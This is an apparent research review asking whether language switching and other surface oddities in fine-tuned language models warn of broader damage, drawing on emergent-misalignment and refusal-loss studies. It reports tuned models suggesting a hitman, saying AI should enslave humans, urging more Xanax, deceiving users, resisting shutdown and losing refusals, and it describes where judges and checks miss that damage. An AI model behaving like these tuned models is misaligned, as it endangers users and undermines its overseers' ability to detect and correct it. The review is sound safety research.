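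These counts cover the reasoning, not the final answers. One person labeled about 150 passages per condition, so where no switches were found, the true rate could still be up to about 2% of passages. An automatic count over 5,156 Greek questions gave similar results. Across the four released SFT models, 97.4% to 98.1% of the reasoning passages were at least 90% Greek, compared with none in the original Qwen and gpt-oss models.

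The training data explain this improvement, since they contained tens of thousands of examples of Greek reasoning. But a model that never switches languages may still have lost an ability. An early version of the Qwen model, trained to reason only in Greek, also never switched. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told it to reason in English about Greek questions, it failed in all 1,000 attempts, whereas the original model had always complied. The early version could still reason in English when the question was in English, but it had lost the ability to follow the instruction. Retraining with matched pairs of Greek and English problems brought compliance back to 44.8%. Two NVIDIA models trained on the same kind of pairs never complied.

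The language count also missed a training run that went wrong by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one version of Qwen three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data.

| Run | Average test score | Replies without the requested answer line | Typical Greek share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
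| Second | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| Third | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

A developer watching the response language would have noticed nothing unusual about the second run, but could have spotted the problem immediately by counting missing answer lines, which takes no more effort. The missing lines may account for part of the lower score, so the lower score isn't clear evidence of lost capability.

The gpt-oss model followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning, it left out the answer line on 70% of Greek questions and lost 7.3 points on general Greek tests, although 97.79% of its reasoning passages stayed in Greek. Adding a few examples with properly formatted answers cut the omissions to 26% and recovered 4.1 of the 7.3 points. In both cases, answer format was more informative than response language.

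Oddities in a model's replies can also come from the testing software. An AI judge initially accepted 23 of 58 answers from the tuned gpt-oss model as grammatical Greek, compared with 32 of 57 from the original, so fine-tuning seemed to have harmed its grammar. But a bug in the program that separates the reasoning from the answer had left a stray marker at the start of otherwise correct answers, and the judge was marking them down for it. With the bug fixed, the judge accepted 40 of the 58, a higher rate than the original's. The bug didn't affect the switching counts, but a check for strange text at the start of replies would have raised a false alarm.

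Accuracy at first seemed to be 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the questions and the answer language the same and varied only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, which is within the noise. At least for accuracy, this counts against the idea that a change of language by itself changes what the model can do.

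Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested whether a reward that ignores language would make the Qwen model stop reasoning in Greek. They trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct, complete and properly formatted answers. Afterward, 98.22% of its reasoning passages were still in Greek, so the drift that Sullivan and Koller's theorems permit did not show up in the choice of language. However, this was a single run on 2,000 prompts, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier work in which a reward for accuracy alone destroyed language consistency in small models.

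### Leaving out English

The mix of languages in training data can damage abilities that have little to do with language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on Basque text for 10,000 steps, with either 20% English mixed in or none. This is continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text rather than replies to prompts.

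To test whether the model could still pick up a pattern from examples, the researchers gave it lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list. The right answer is the largest number, which can be found without knowing any particular language. Without English in the training mix, accuracy on a set of such puzzles fell from 44.67% to nearly zero within the first few training steps and recovered only to 20.12%. With English, it ended at 43.43%. Including English only during the first tenth of training worked almost as well, which suggests that the critical period is at the start.

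Perplexity, the usual measure of training progress, didn't reveal this collapse. It is lower when a model predicts text better, and on Basque it ended at 3.58 for the model trained without English and 3.35 for the one trained with it. Accuracy on Basque multiple-choice questions didn't clearly separate the two models until around step 3,000. Two other signals appeared much sooner. The model trained without English became far worse at predicting the answer labels in those questions, and by step 100 its weights had moved seven times as far as the other model's.

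Elhady and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, accuracy and weight movement. They did not track the language of replies, so it is unclear whether a language check would have caught the damage. A model trained only on Basque might well start answering in Basque, but its training data would explain that without any loss of ability. The number puzzles come closest to a surface check, since a simple program can score them, but they test an ability directly rather than looking for oddities in ordinary replies.

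These results support checking early more than they support checking language. The problem appeared in a few number puzzles within a few steps, but took thousands of steps to become obvious in the Basque tests. However, narrow fine-tuning may rarely cause such a collapse. This run changed all the model's weights and used billions of tokens. With LoRA, the weights changed much less and the model largely kept its ability to follow patterns. The newer Llama 3.1 8B lost almost nothing even when all its weights were trained without English.

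### Switches that the training data explain

The mix of languages in training is enough to explain a switch into the language of most training replies, as in Rahmati and colleagues' English-tuned Llama. It also explains switches after training on prompts and replies in different languages, as with SDRRL. Pangolin's switch to German is similar, except that the language came from the reward. These cases need not involve any damage beyond the change in response language, and a developer could anticipate them by listing the languages of the prompts, replies and rewards before training.

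The extra English after SFT in the *TLPO* experiments is harder to classify. Accuracy also fell substantially, as the warning-sign claim would predict. But English terms in the training replies might have caused the extra English without any wider damage, and the averages don't show whether the models that used more English also lost the most accuracy. Even if they did, that would only link the extra English to lost capability. None of these experiments tested whether the models had become more willing to cause harm.

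## Surface anomalies in narrowly fine-tuned models that misbehave

Researchers have trained many models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, and some also write visibly odd replies. If surface anomalies are correlated with deeper damage, the correlation should appear in these models.

### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known case, first reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each example reply contained only code with a security flaw. The training data never mentioned security, and nothing in the replies warned the user. The code in one reply copied a file as requested, then let every account on the computer modify it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time when given new requests.

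The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also judged the replies, scoring each from 0 to 100 for harm and separately for coherence, and the researchers dropped the incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. When a user complained about their husband, the tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. It also said that AI should enslave humans.

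For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure code, one on the same insecure code but with a user who explicitly asked for it, and one to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in a similar way, so training on code, even insecure code, was not enough by itself. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent matters, because it is bad behavior to hide flaws from an unsuspecting user but not to supply them for a security lesson.

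The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, having each model complete 240 unfinished sentences. They counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version did significantly worse than its secure-code version. For a sentence that began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the insecure version wrote that the speaker went after the betrayer with a gun.

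GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one of two. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the affected models had mostly learned to write insecure code. These 12 models would make a good test set for a surface check, because they all learned from the same examples but only some were damaged. An anomaly that appeared equally in all 12 would reflect only the training data.

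### Code in answer to ordinary questions

The clearest surface changes appeared in the insecure-code version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's programming model. Follow-up work found that only 6% of its replies were misaligned but 33% were incoherent, and that it often answered unrelated questions with code. This format drift comes from the training data, in which every example reply was code. It doesn't indicate harm by itself, because the base model trained on secure code also answered every question with code.

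Format affects how often misalignment shows up. When Betley and colleagues told the insecure GPT-4o to answer in JSON, or gave it a Python template to fill in, its misalignment rate rose. The Python template raised the rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on number sequences that another copy of GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be evil. They deleted the instruction before training, but the sequences contained many numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Again, the more closely a question resembled the training examples in form, the more often the tuned model gave a misaligned answer. Models tuned on ordinary number sequences had misalignment rates at or near zero.

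Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, summarizes a similar result from nine open models. After training on insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07%, and the rate doubled when the prompt asked for a structured data format.

In all these tests the user asked for the format, so they don't show that a model which drifts into code unprompted is more likely to be misaligned. But they suggest first reading the replies that drift into the trained format, since a tuned model may misbehave most there. A developer can also ask test questions in that format directly instead of waiting for drift.

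Code replies are hard to score, however. To test the base model, Betley and colleagues had to put each question inside a small web application so that the model could answer in code. Some answers listed harmless plans for a ruler of the world but included a command that deletes all the files on a computer. A judge would call that misaligned, but the model may only be writing insecure code, as it was trained to do. The researchers therefore raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining misaligned replies contained something worse than bad code. They still advise caution about the exact rates. For example, a snippet that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as either misalignment or just bad code.

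### Fluent models that misbehave

Later models show that misalignment can occur without the broken output seen in the Qwen coder model. The researchers who measured the coder model's incoherence also trained ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful advice in plain English about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
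| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Insecure code | 6% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Harmful advice on one subject | 18% to 39% | Under 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, with the smallest possible LoRA add-on in one layer | Harmful advice on one subject | 9.5% to 21.5% | Under 0.5% |

A check that flagged models at 10% incoherence would catch the first model and miss the others, which are more misaligned. Counting mentions of the training subject wouldn't help much either. About 90% of the sports model's misaligned replies had nothing to do with sport, and medicine didn't come up unusually often in the medical model's replies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports comparable misalignment rates on prompts outside the training subjects: 26.8% for medical fine-tunes, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports.

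The likely reason is that format drift is visible only when the trained format doesn't suit the question. Code is a strange reply to a question about boredom, while a paragraph of fluent English advice looks normal. A model fine-tuned on harmful advice can therefore use its trained format everywhere without anyone noticing. This matters because training on harmful advice easily produces misalignment. OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not.

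High coherence doesn't quite rule out language switching, because a judge could give full marks for coherence to a sensible answer in Chinese. But models that are more than 99% coherent are unlikely to be garbling many replies with stray words from other languages, so at least that form of switching was probably rare.

Language models generated most of these datasets, but Betley and colleagues note that misalignment from incorrect human-written answers correlated strongly with incoherence. Developers often train on human-written text, so surface signs might work better on their data than on the polished synthetic sets.

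Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of coherence and misalignment. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight behaviors separately: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and computed, for every behavior,

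shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 50% of replies before training and 75% afterward has a shift of 0.5, because its rate has risen halfway from 50% to 100%. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Fall in coherent replies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 11.1 |
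| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Domingues and colleagues conclude that lost coherence looks like a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a direct sign of misalignment. Their figures support the warning-sign claim slightly more than that conclusion suggests. Across the eight models, the table's two columns have a correlation of about 0.73. But much of this comes from the bottom two models, which hardly changed in any respect, and without them the correlation drops to about 0.39. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA may have missed the parts of the network that matter. A fall in coherence may therefore show mainly that the fine-tuning took effect. Since every dataset in the table was harmful, these averages also can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

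Domingues and colleagues, like Betley and colleagues, use coherence scores to discard incoherent replies before they count misaligned ones. This keeps nonsense from being counted as misaligned, but it also removes many of the replies that a surface check would flag. A reply that was both garbled and harmful would be left out of the misalignment rate. The published rates therefore don't show whether a model's odd replies are also its harmful ones.

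EMERGE also shows that a short test can miss damage in a fine-tuned model. On the original eight questions, models tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, yet their shift toward discrimination was 0.18. Models tuned on bad math also averaged 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 toward deception. Across all 104 fine-tunes, results on the eight questions correlate well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84), but they account for only 28% of the variation in deception. A developer who used these questions to validate a language-switching check might therefore record a false alarm when the check had correctly flagged a model that had become deceptive.

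### When a judge mistakes oddness for harm

A judge model may score a reply as harmful because it is odd, which would make surface anomalies look like better warning signs than they are.

In one project, students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including customer support, fiction and database queries. They asked each tuned model 48 questions, 15 times each, and scored the replies with the usual judge instructions. Some models seemed to have become misaligned. When the students read the replies, they found that many of the flagged ones answered everyday questions in JSON or SQL, a database query language.

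The students then described the training data to the judge and asked it to look for a real change of character instead of a habit carried over from training. The judge no longer counted the JSON and SQL replies as misaligned, and all the misalignment rates fell. The students concluded that the finance and fiction datasets had caused traces of misalignment on certain types of question. The new instructions may have made the judge too lenient in some cases, because a reply can be harmful and still follow the style of its training data. For example, one model that had learned to write in capitals used them to tell a user to take more Xanax.

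The capitals came from a separate test of whether surface patterns could cause misalignment by themselves. The students altered the punctuation or capitalization of a chat dataset and trained a model on each version. None of the altered versions led to significantly more misalignment than the original. This is some evidence that a model can pick up an odd style without becoming more misaligned, but it is weak because the original dataset already contained some bad advice.

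One reply from the fiction-tuned model combined a language switch with dangerous advice. A user with no training planned to try scuba gear in the ocean off Tenerife. The model gave some sensible warnings in a long, rambling answer, but also congratulated the user on doing it alone. One sentence about checking the breathing equipment began with "Pero para charlar" (Spanish for "but to chat").

This is the closest example of language switching serving as a warning sign, but it is a single anecdote. Tenerife is a Spanish island, so the prompt may have made Spanish words more likely. The rambling was also far easier to notice than the Spanish. The standard line-by-line check and a count of unusual scripts would probably both have missed three Spanish words in a line of English.

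Larger experiments confirm that judges are unreliable on broken output. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Two of the datasets taught the models to answer with one letter or with yes or no, and the Qwen models then tended to answer the harmful requests in the same way. A single letter can't help anyone carry out a harmful request, but Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, labeled many such replies unsafe.

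Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured incoherence by perplexity, meaning how unpredictable each reply was to the older model GPT-2. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found that the measured rate of harm rose with perplexity. Anyone who plotted these numbers without reading the replies would see the pattern that the warning-sign claim predicts, but the judge's scoring would have produced it. Replies in an unexpected language could cause the same confusion, particularly since GPT-2 was trained mainly on English and would probably give them high perplexity. For a fair test, researchers would have to translate such replies before judging them or have people read them.

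The choice of judge matters even when replies are fluent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general instructions, which rarely led to broken output, Llama Guard's harm ratings did not match a second judge's ratings of whether the model had complied.

### Running out of tokens

The closest test of an anomaly that can be counted without a judge comes from Kaplan's October 2026 study. Kaplan counted how often fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B failed to reach an answer, measured misbehavior in the same fine-tunes, and included a matched harmless fine-tune for comparison. The model reasons before it answers, and it sometimes used up the 8,000 tokens allowed for both before giving an answer.

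Kaplan fine-tuned the model on 6,000 medical questions whose answers were all correct, all subtly harmful, or a mix of the two. The behavioral tests measured whether the model would turn down power or resources it didn't need, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests.

| Measure | Original model | Tuned on correct advice | Tuned on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it ran out of tokens at least once | Almost none | 30% | 40% |
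| Turned down extra power or resources | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Refused harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Running out of tokens is not a reliable warning sign of harmful fine-tuning, because any natural threshold, such as 10% of questions, would also flag the harmless fine-tune. A developer who compared the harmful fine-tune only with the original model would miss this. Kaplan judges the gap between 30% and 40% too small to tell the two fine-tunes apart and concludes that the count shows that a reasoning model has changed, "but not how".

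The ten-point gap could be due to chance. It would be about three standard errors if the 395 questions were separate, but most were rewordings of 60 basic questions, and Kaplan found that such overlap could triple the variance of a comparison. If it did so here, the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual cutoff of two. The models trained on mixtures of correct and harmful advice ran out about as often as these two, so the count didn't clearly follow the amount of harmful data.

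Counting unfinished answers would have given evaluators a reason to look further at a model that passed the standard behavioral tests. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model seemed as willing to turn down extra power as the one trained on correct advice. When Kaplan repeated the test with reasoning switched off, the two models differed by 30 percentage points, so the reasoning had kept the change from showing in the answers. However, the count would have given the same reason to look further at the harmless fine-tune, so it could not show on its own which model had been damaged.

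The anomaly can also occur without any training. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each test question, written as if the original model had given the advice. The model then left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. Here the failures did depend on harmful content, but the answers the model completed were no worse than before.

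Measurements that take more work have the same weakness. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct advice shifted this measurement without making the model's behavior less aligned, and the shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content.

These results don't apply directly to language switching. Running out of tokens is a problem of length, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before it answers, never ran out. Unwanted Chinese might be more specific to harmful training than unfinished reasoning is. Kaplan's results don't support that claim, though, and establishing it would require the same kind of comparison.

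### Side effects that the data don't reveal

Reading the training data often isn't enough to catch problems, which is one reason to check a model's output. In a recent example from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the problem was discovered only after release.

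One system automatically searches for datasets that read like ordinary training data but make a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if it were the 19th century. The search produced 6,575 of these datasets, each with about 150 examples. When 21 machine learning researchers looked at a sample and tried to pick a behavior that each dataset would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

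Some of these side effects are easy to count. After training on one set of everyday questions, the model apologized repeatedly when criticized, which a simple program could detect. Many of the datasets also caused more than one of the eight behaviors. About two-thirds of those in the sample made the model more likely to resist being shut down, whatever behavior the search had targeted. Ye and colleagues suspect that the tuned models had become more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often met with a stock refusal. If so, the change reflects fewer stock refusals rather than a new desire to survive, but it still shows that one small dataset can shift several behaviors together.

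Their survey of earlier work includes 21 datasets whose side effects ranged from a fondness for certain animals to "language" and an evil persona. The method behind them starts with an instruction s, which tells a model to have some trait. It then scores every example in an ordinary dataset, with prompt x and reply y, by

score = log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

A high score means that the instruction makes the reply more probable, even if the reply never mentions the trait. Training a model on the highest-scoring examples can give it the trait. For example, if the instruction were to answer in Spanish, the method would select the replies that this instruction made slightly more probable.

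This weakens the language check's assumption that a switch is stronger evidence of damage when the new language doesn't appear in the training data. A faint statistical pattern in the data could cause such a switch without disturbing the model more generally. Only an unlucky dataset would do this by accident, but Ye and colleagues found thousands of surprising datasets, which suggests that they are not especially rare.

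### No count of both in the same fine-tunes

No published experiment appears to have counted both spontaneous language switching and broad misalignment in the same fine-tuned models. The side effects of the 21 datasets include both a change of language and an evil persona, but Ye and colleagues don't report whether any single dataset caused both.

Hawkins and colleagues had suitable models for studying language switching, with more than 350 small models tuned on harmless data in nine languages. However, they translated replies to harmful non-English requests into English before passing them to the judge, which would have hidden any case where a model answered a Portuguese request in English. They also measured compliance with harmful requests, not emergent misalignment.

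Researchers could fill the gap without training new models. Ye and colleagues saved their tuned models' replies, rescored them with a stricter judge, and rejected the 2,544 of 9,119 candidate datasets that no longer clearly raised the intended behavior. Running a language classifier over all those replies would show whether models tuned on the accepted datasets switched languages more often than models tuned on the rejected ones. The rejected datasets are an imperfect comparison group, since some may have caused other harmful behaviors. The 104 fine-tunes in EMERGE would allow a better comparison, because 12 of the 13 datasets have a harmless version with the same prompts.

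If language switches are rare, comparing their rates between models would require many replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. That calculation was for misaligned answers, but the same arithmetic applies to replies in the wrong language.

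## Safety tests of models fine-tuned in different languages

Lost refusals are easier to count than cases of emergent misalignment. Several teams have measured how often models comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning in different languages, and one team also recorded the language of the replies.

### Harmless data in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues started with 1,000 everyday English prompts and replies, none about safety, and had a language model translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small chat models on each version, repeating every run with three random seeds. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language used for fine-tuning. Native speakers corrected the translated requests, and a judge model decided whether each reply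 complied.

The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied, before and after one pass through the data.

| Model | Tuning language | English requests | Requests in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same |
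| Llama 3.2, 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Of the nine tuning languages, Hindi weakened the small Gemma's English refusals the most, and Portuguese led to the highest compliance with requests in the tuning language. Reducing the LoRA update to a quarter of its strength lessened the damage, but the Hindi-tuned model still complied with 44.8% of English requests.

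A lower rate doesn't always mean a safer model. The small Qwen also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so its drop to 4.8% in Hindi probably reflects general damage to the model. Low rates before tuning can also mislead, because a model with poor Portuguese may be unable to help a criminal even when it doesn't refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sorts models' non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili by type. Real refusals made up 17.9% of them, and in 79.2% the model objected to the language or gave no usable answer. Some of Gemma's increase in Portuguese may therefore come from better Portuguese, though that can't explain the increase in English.

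English tests alone would miss some of the damage. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally complied with fewer English requests after tuning in another language, but the version tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before.

It would help developers to be able to use the tuning language to predict the damage. Hawkins and colleagues ranked the languages by how much online data exists for each and compared the ranking with the change in compliance. For English requests, the rank correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57 across the six models, and none was statistically significant. But with only nine languages per model, the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation. For requests in the tuning language, the correlations were significant for the small Gemma and Llama models (0.70 and 0.84), where compliance rose more, in relative terms, in languages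 with more online data.

Hawkins and colleagues noticed that the models answered a few English requests in the tuning language, and that larger models did so less often, but they did not count response languages. Larger models also had smaller safety changes, so switching and damage may have been loosely correlated. But small models may simply be easier to disturb in both ways, and the models switched into the tuning language because their training data were in it. The English-tuned Gemma is harder to reconcile with the claim that switching warns of damage. Its compliance with English requests more than doubled, but its training had given it no new language to switch into, so a language check would probably have missed the change.

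The internal measurements don't support general disturbance as the explanation. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then measured how far fine-tuning moved this difference. In five of the six models, fine-tuning on English data moved it farthest, but the English-tuned versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rates.

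### Refusals and response language in the same models

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, taught versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse again after other developers had removed the models' refusals by deleting the internal direction that produces them. They trained with DPO, using a refusal as the preferred reply and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The test set had 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

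The table gives averages over the 12 languages.

| Model | Version | Harmful replies | Replies in the language of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Original | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 8B | Refusals removed | 59.4% | 91% |
| Llama 8B | Retrained on English refusals | 2.5% | 68% |
| Llama 70B | Original | 3.0% | 100% |
| Llama 70B | Refusals removed | 67.9% | 100% |
| Llama 70B | Retrained on English refusals | 5.1% | 100% |

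The first two rows fit the warning-sign claim, since the 8B model became much more harmful and also began to switch languages. The other rows don't fit it, because the 70B model lost its refusals just as thoroughly but stayed in the right language, and the retrained 8B model switched most when it was safest. A check that flagged any model below 95% would catch the damaged 8B model, miss the damaged 70B model and wrongly flag the retrained 8B model.

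When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on equal numbers of refusals in all 12 languages, again only about 68% of replies were in the right language. For French requests, the share fell from 97.9% to 22.3%. A copy trained only on German refusals answered German requests in German just 17% of the time. English training data could explain why the repaired model refused in English, but it can't explain these results.

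The German-trained copy switched languages in a way its training data don't explain, which had seemed the more promising kind of warning sign, yet its harmful replies to German requests fell from 26.2% to 1.2%. Retraining probably revived an earlier tendency to refuse in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the safest model in the comparison, has an extreme form of this tendency and answers harmful requests in almost any language with the same English sentence. Developers should therefore look for language switching on harmless prompts, where a refusal is unlikely to cause it.

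The 8B experiments allow a rough test of whether language switching tracks harm. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained 12 copies of the model, each on one language, and published how often each copy gave harmful replies and how often it replied in the right language, for every test language. When both rates are averaged over the test languages, their rank correlation across the copies is about 0.07. If switching tracked harm, the correlation should be clearly negative. Twelve copies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but there is no sign of one in these results.

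Language switching did not track general knowledge either. The 8B model's average score on a multilingual knowledge test was 52.35 before the English-only retraining and 52.36 after. On short writing tasks in the six less-resourced languages, a judge's rating for correctness fell from 2.05 to 1.14 out of 5. However, the judge may have marked replies down for being in the wrong language, so the drop may just reflect the switching itself.

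The 70B results show that a model can lose its refusals and still reply in the user's language. We can't tell from these models how often the two behaviors change together after ordinary fine-tuning, because someone removed their refusals on purpose, every later run trained refusals back in, and nobody tested them for emergent misalignment.

### Harmful English training, tested in other languages

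*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language made models less safe in many others, though they could still answer questions in those languages.

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests whether emergent misalignment also spreads across languages. Researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model from the company Cohere, on harmful text in English only, then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, though Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) says that its strength varied significantly between language pairs. The researchers also found what seems to be a shared misalignment direction inside the model. Misalignment spread most strongly to languages whose internal representations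 overlapped most with that direction.

The usefulness of a language check depends on the language of the harmful replies. If the tuned model gave harmful Hindi answers to Hindi questions, the check would find nothing wrong, however many replies were collected. If seven out of ten damaged models behaved this way, the check's sensitivity could not exceed 30%, even if it caught the other three. This outcome is plausible because a harmful tendency that many languages share can appear without a change of language.

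The model might instead have answered Hindi questions in English. The small Llama that Rahmati and colleagues tuned only on English did much the same with many French questions. The check would then flag the damaged model, but it would probably also flag a model tuned on harmless English text. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to count the responses in each language from both the misaligned model and a harmless English-tuned control.

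Another volunteer team fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful data and did find more odd replies afterward. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes the test prompts, which were harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The team labeled replies "confused" if they were in the wrong language, translated the request instead of answering it, or were incoherent. About 30% of the original model's replies were confused, compared with 44% to 45% after fine-tuning in English.

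This is one of the few results in which surface anomalies increased after harmful training, but it is preliminary and hard to interpret. The team doesn't report results for a model tuned on harmless data, so any fine-tuning might have had the same effect. When a prompt mixes languages, it is also unclear which language the model should answer in, and the "confused" label covers much more than language switching.

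The same experiment shows a problem with scoring every reply as either safe or unsafe. On that scale the original model would look 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the requests. The other replies counted as safe were confused. If a judge counts every reply in the wrong language as safe, a model that switches more will seem less harmful, which could hide a real link between switching and damage. Llama Guard had the opposite error, labeling harmless one-letter answers unsafe. Any study that compares switching with harm therefore needs a separate category for replies that neither refuse nor help.

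### When the language changes the answer

A language switch might also affect content directly. The clearest evidence comes from political questions. Anthropic noticed that earlier Claude models sometimes leaned closer to a government's official position when users wrote in the local language. The answers left out information that contradicted the official view, though Anthropic saw no outright falsehoods in them.

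Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of this tendency. The company asked several models questions that are controversial in particular countries, once in English and once in a local language. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each answer from 1 (opposed to the government's position) to 10 (full agreement), with 5 being balanced. Answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the government significantly more in the local language. The gap was much smaller for Opus 4.5 and slightly larger again for Opus 4.6. These gaps are probably larger than those for a typical country because Anthropic reports results for four countries where it had already found a strong effect.

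One question in Chinese was whether Tibet is part of China. Sonnet 4.5 said yes and offered to talk about history, culture or tourism. Opus 4.5 also gave the view of the Tibetan government-in-exile and mentioned China's military occupation in 1950. Opus 4.6 acknowledged a dispute but mentioned neither the government-in-exile's view nor the occupation. Anthropic credits the improvement since Sonnet 4.5 to training meant to make answers more consistent across languages, so the link between language and political content can change.

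Other companies' models show similar differences. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in all three models tested, the balance of answers on geopolitical questions depended on the language. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal differences after translating its English prompts into Russian, French and Chinese.

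The most likely cause is the training text in each language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favorable to the Chinese government.

Safety can depend on language in the same way. Before anyone removed its refusals, Llama 8B gave harmful replies to 0.6% of English requests and 34.6% of Latvian ones, and it answered 99.9% of the Latvian requests in Latvian. Less safety training in Latvian could explain the difference in harmful replies without any fault in how the model chooses its reply language.

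In all these comparisons, the question changed language along with the answer. When a model switches spontaneously, the question is still in English, so it is uncertain whether an unexpected Chinese reply would have the same slant as a reply to a Chinese question. Researchers could test this by asking in English and requesting an answer in Chinese.

These differences also exist before any narrow fine-tuning. If a tuned model switches to Chinese and gives a slanted answer, a developer should ask the original model to answer the same question in Chinese. If that answer has the same slant, the fine-tuning may have changed only which language the model chooses.

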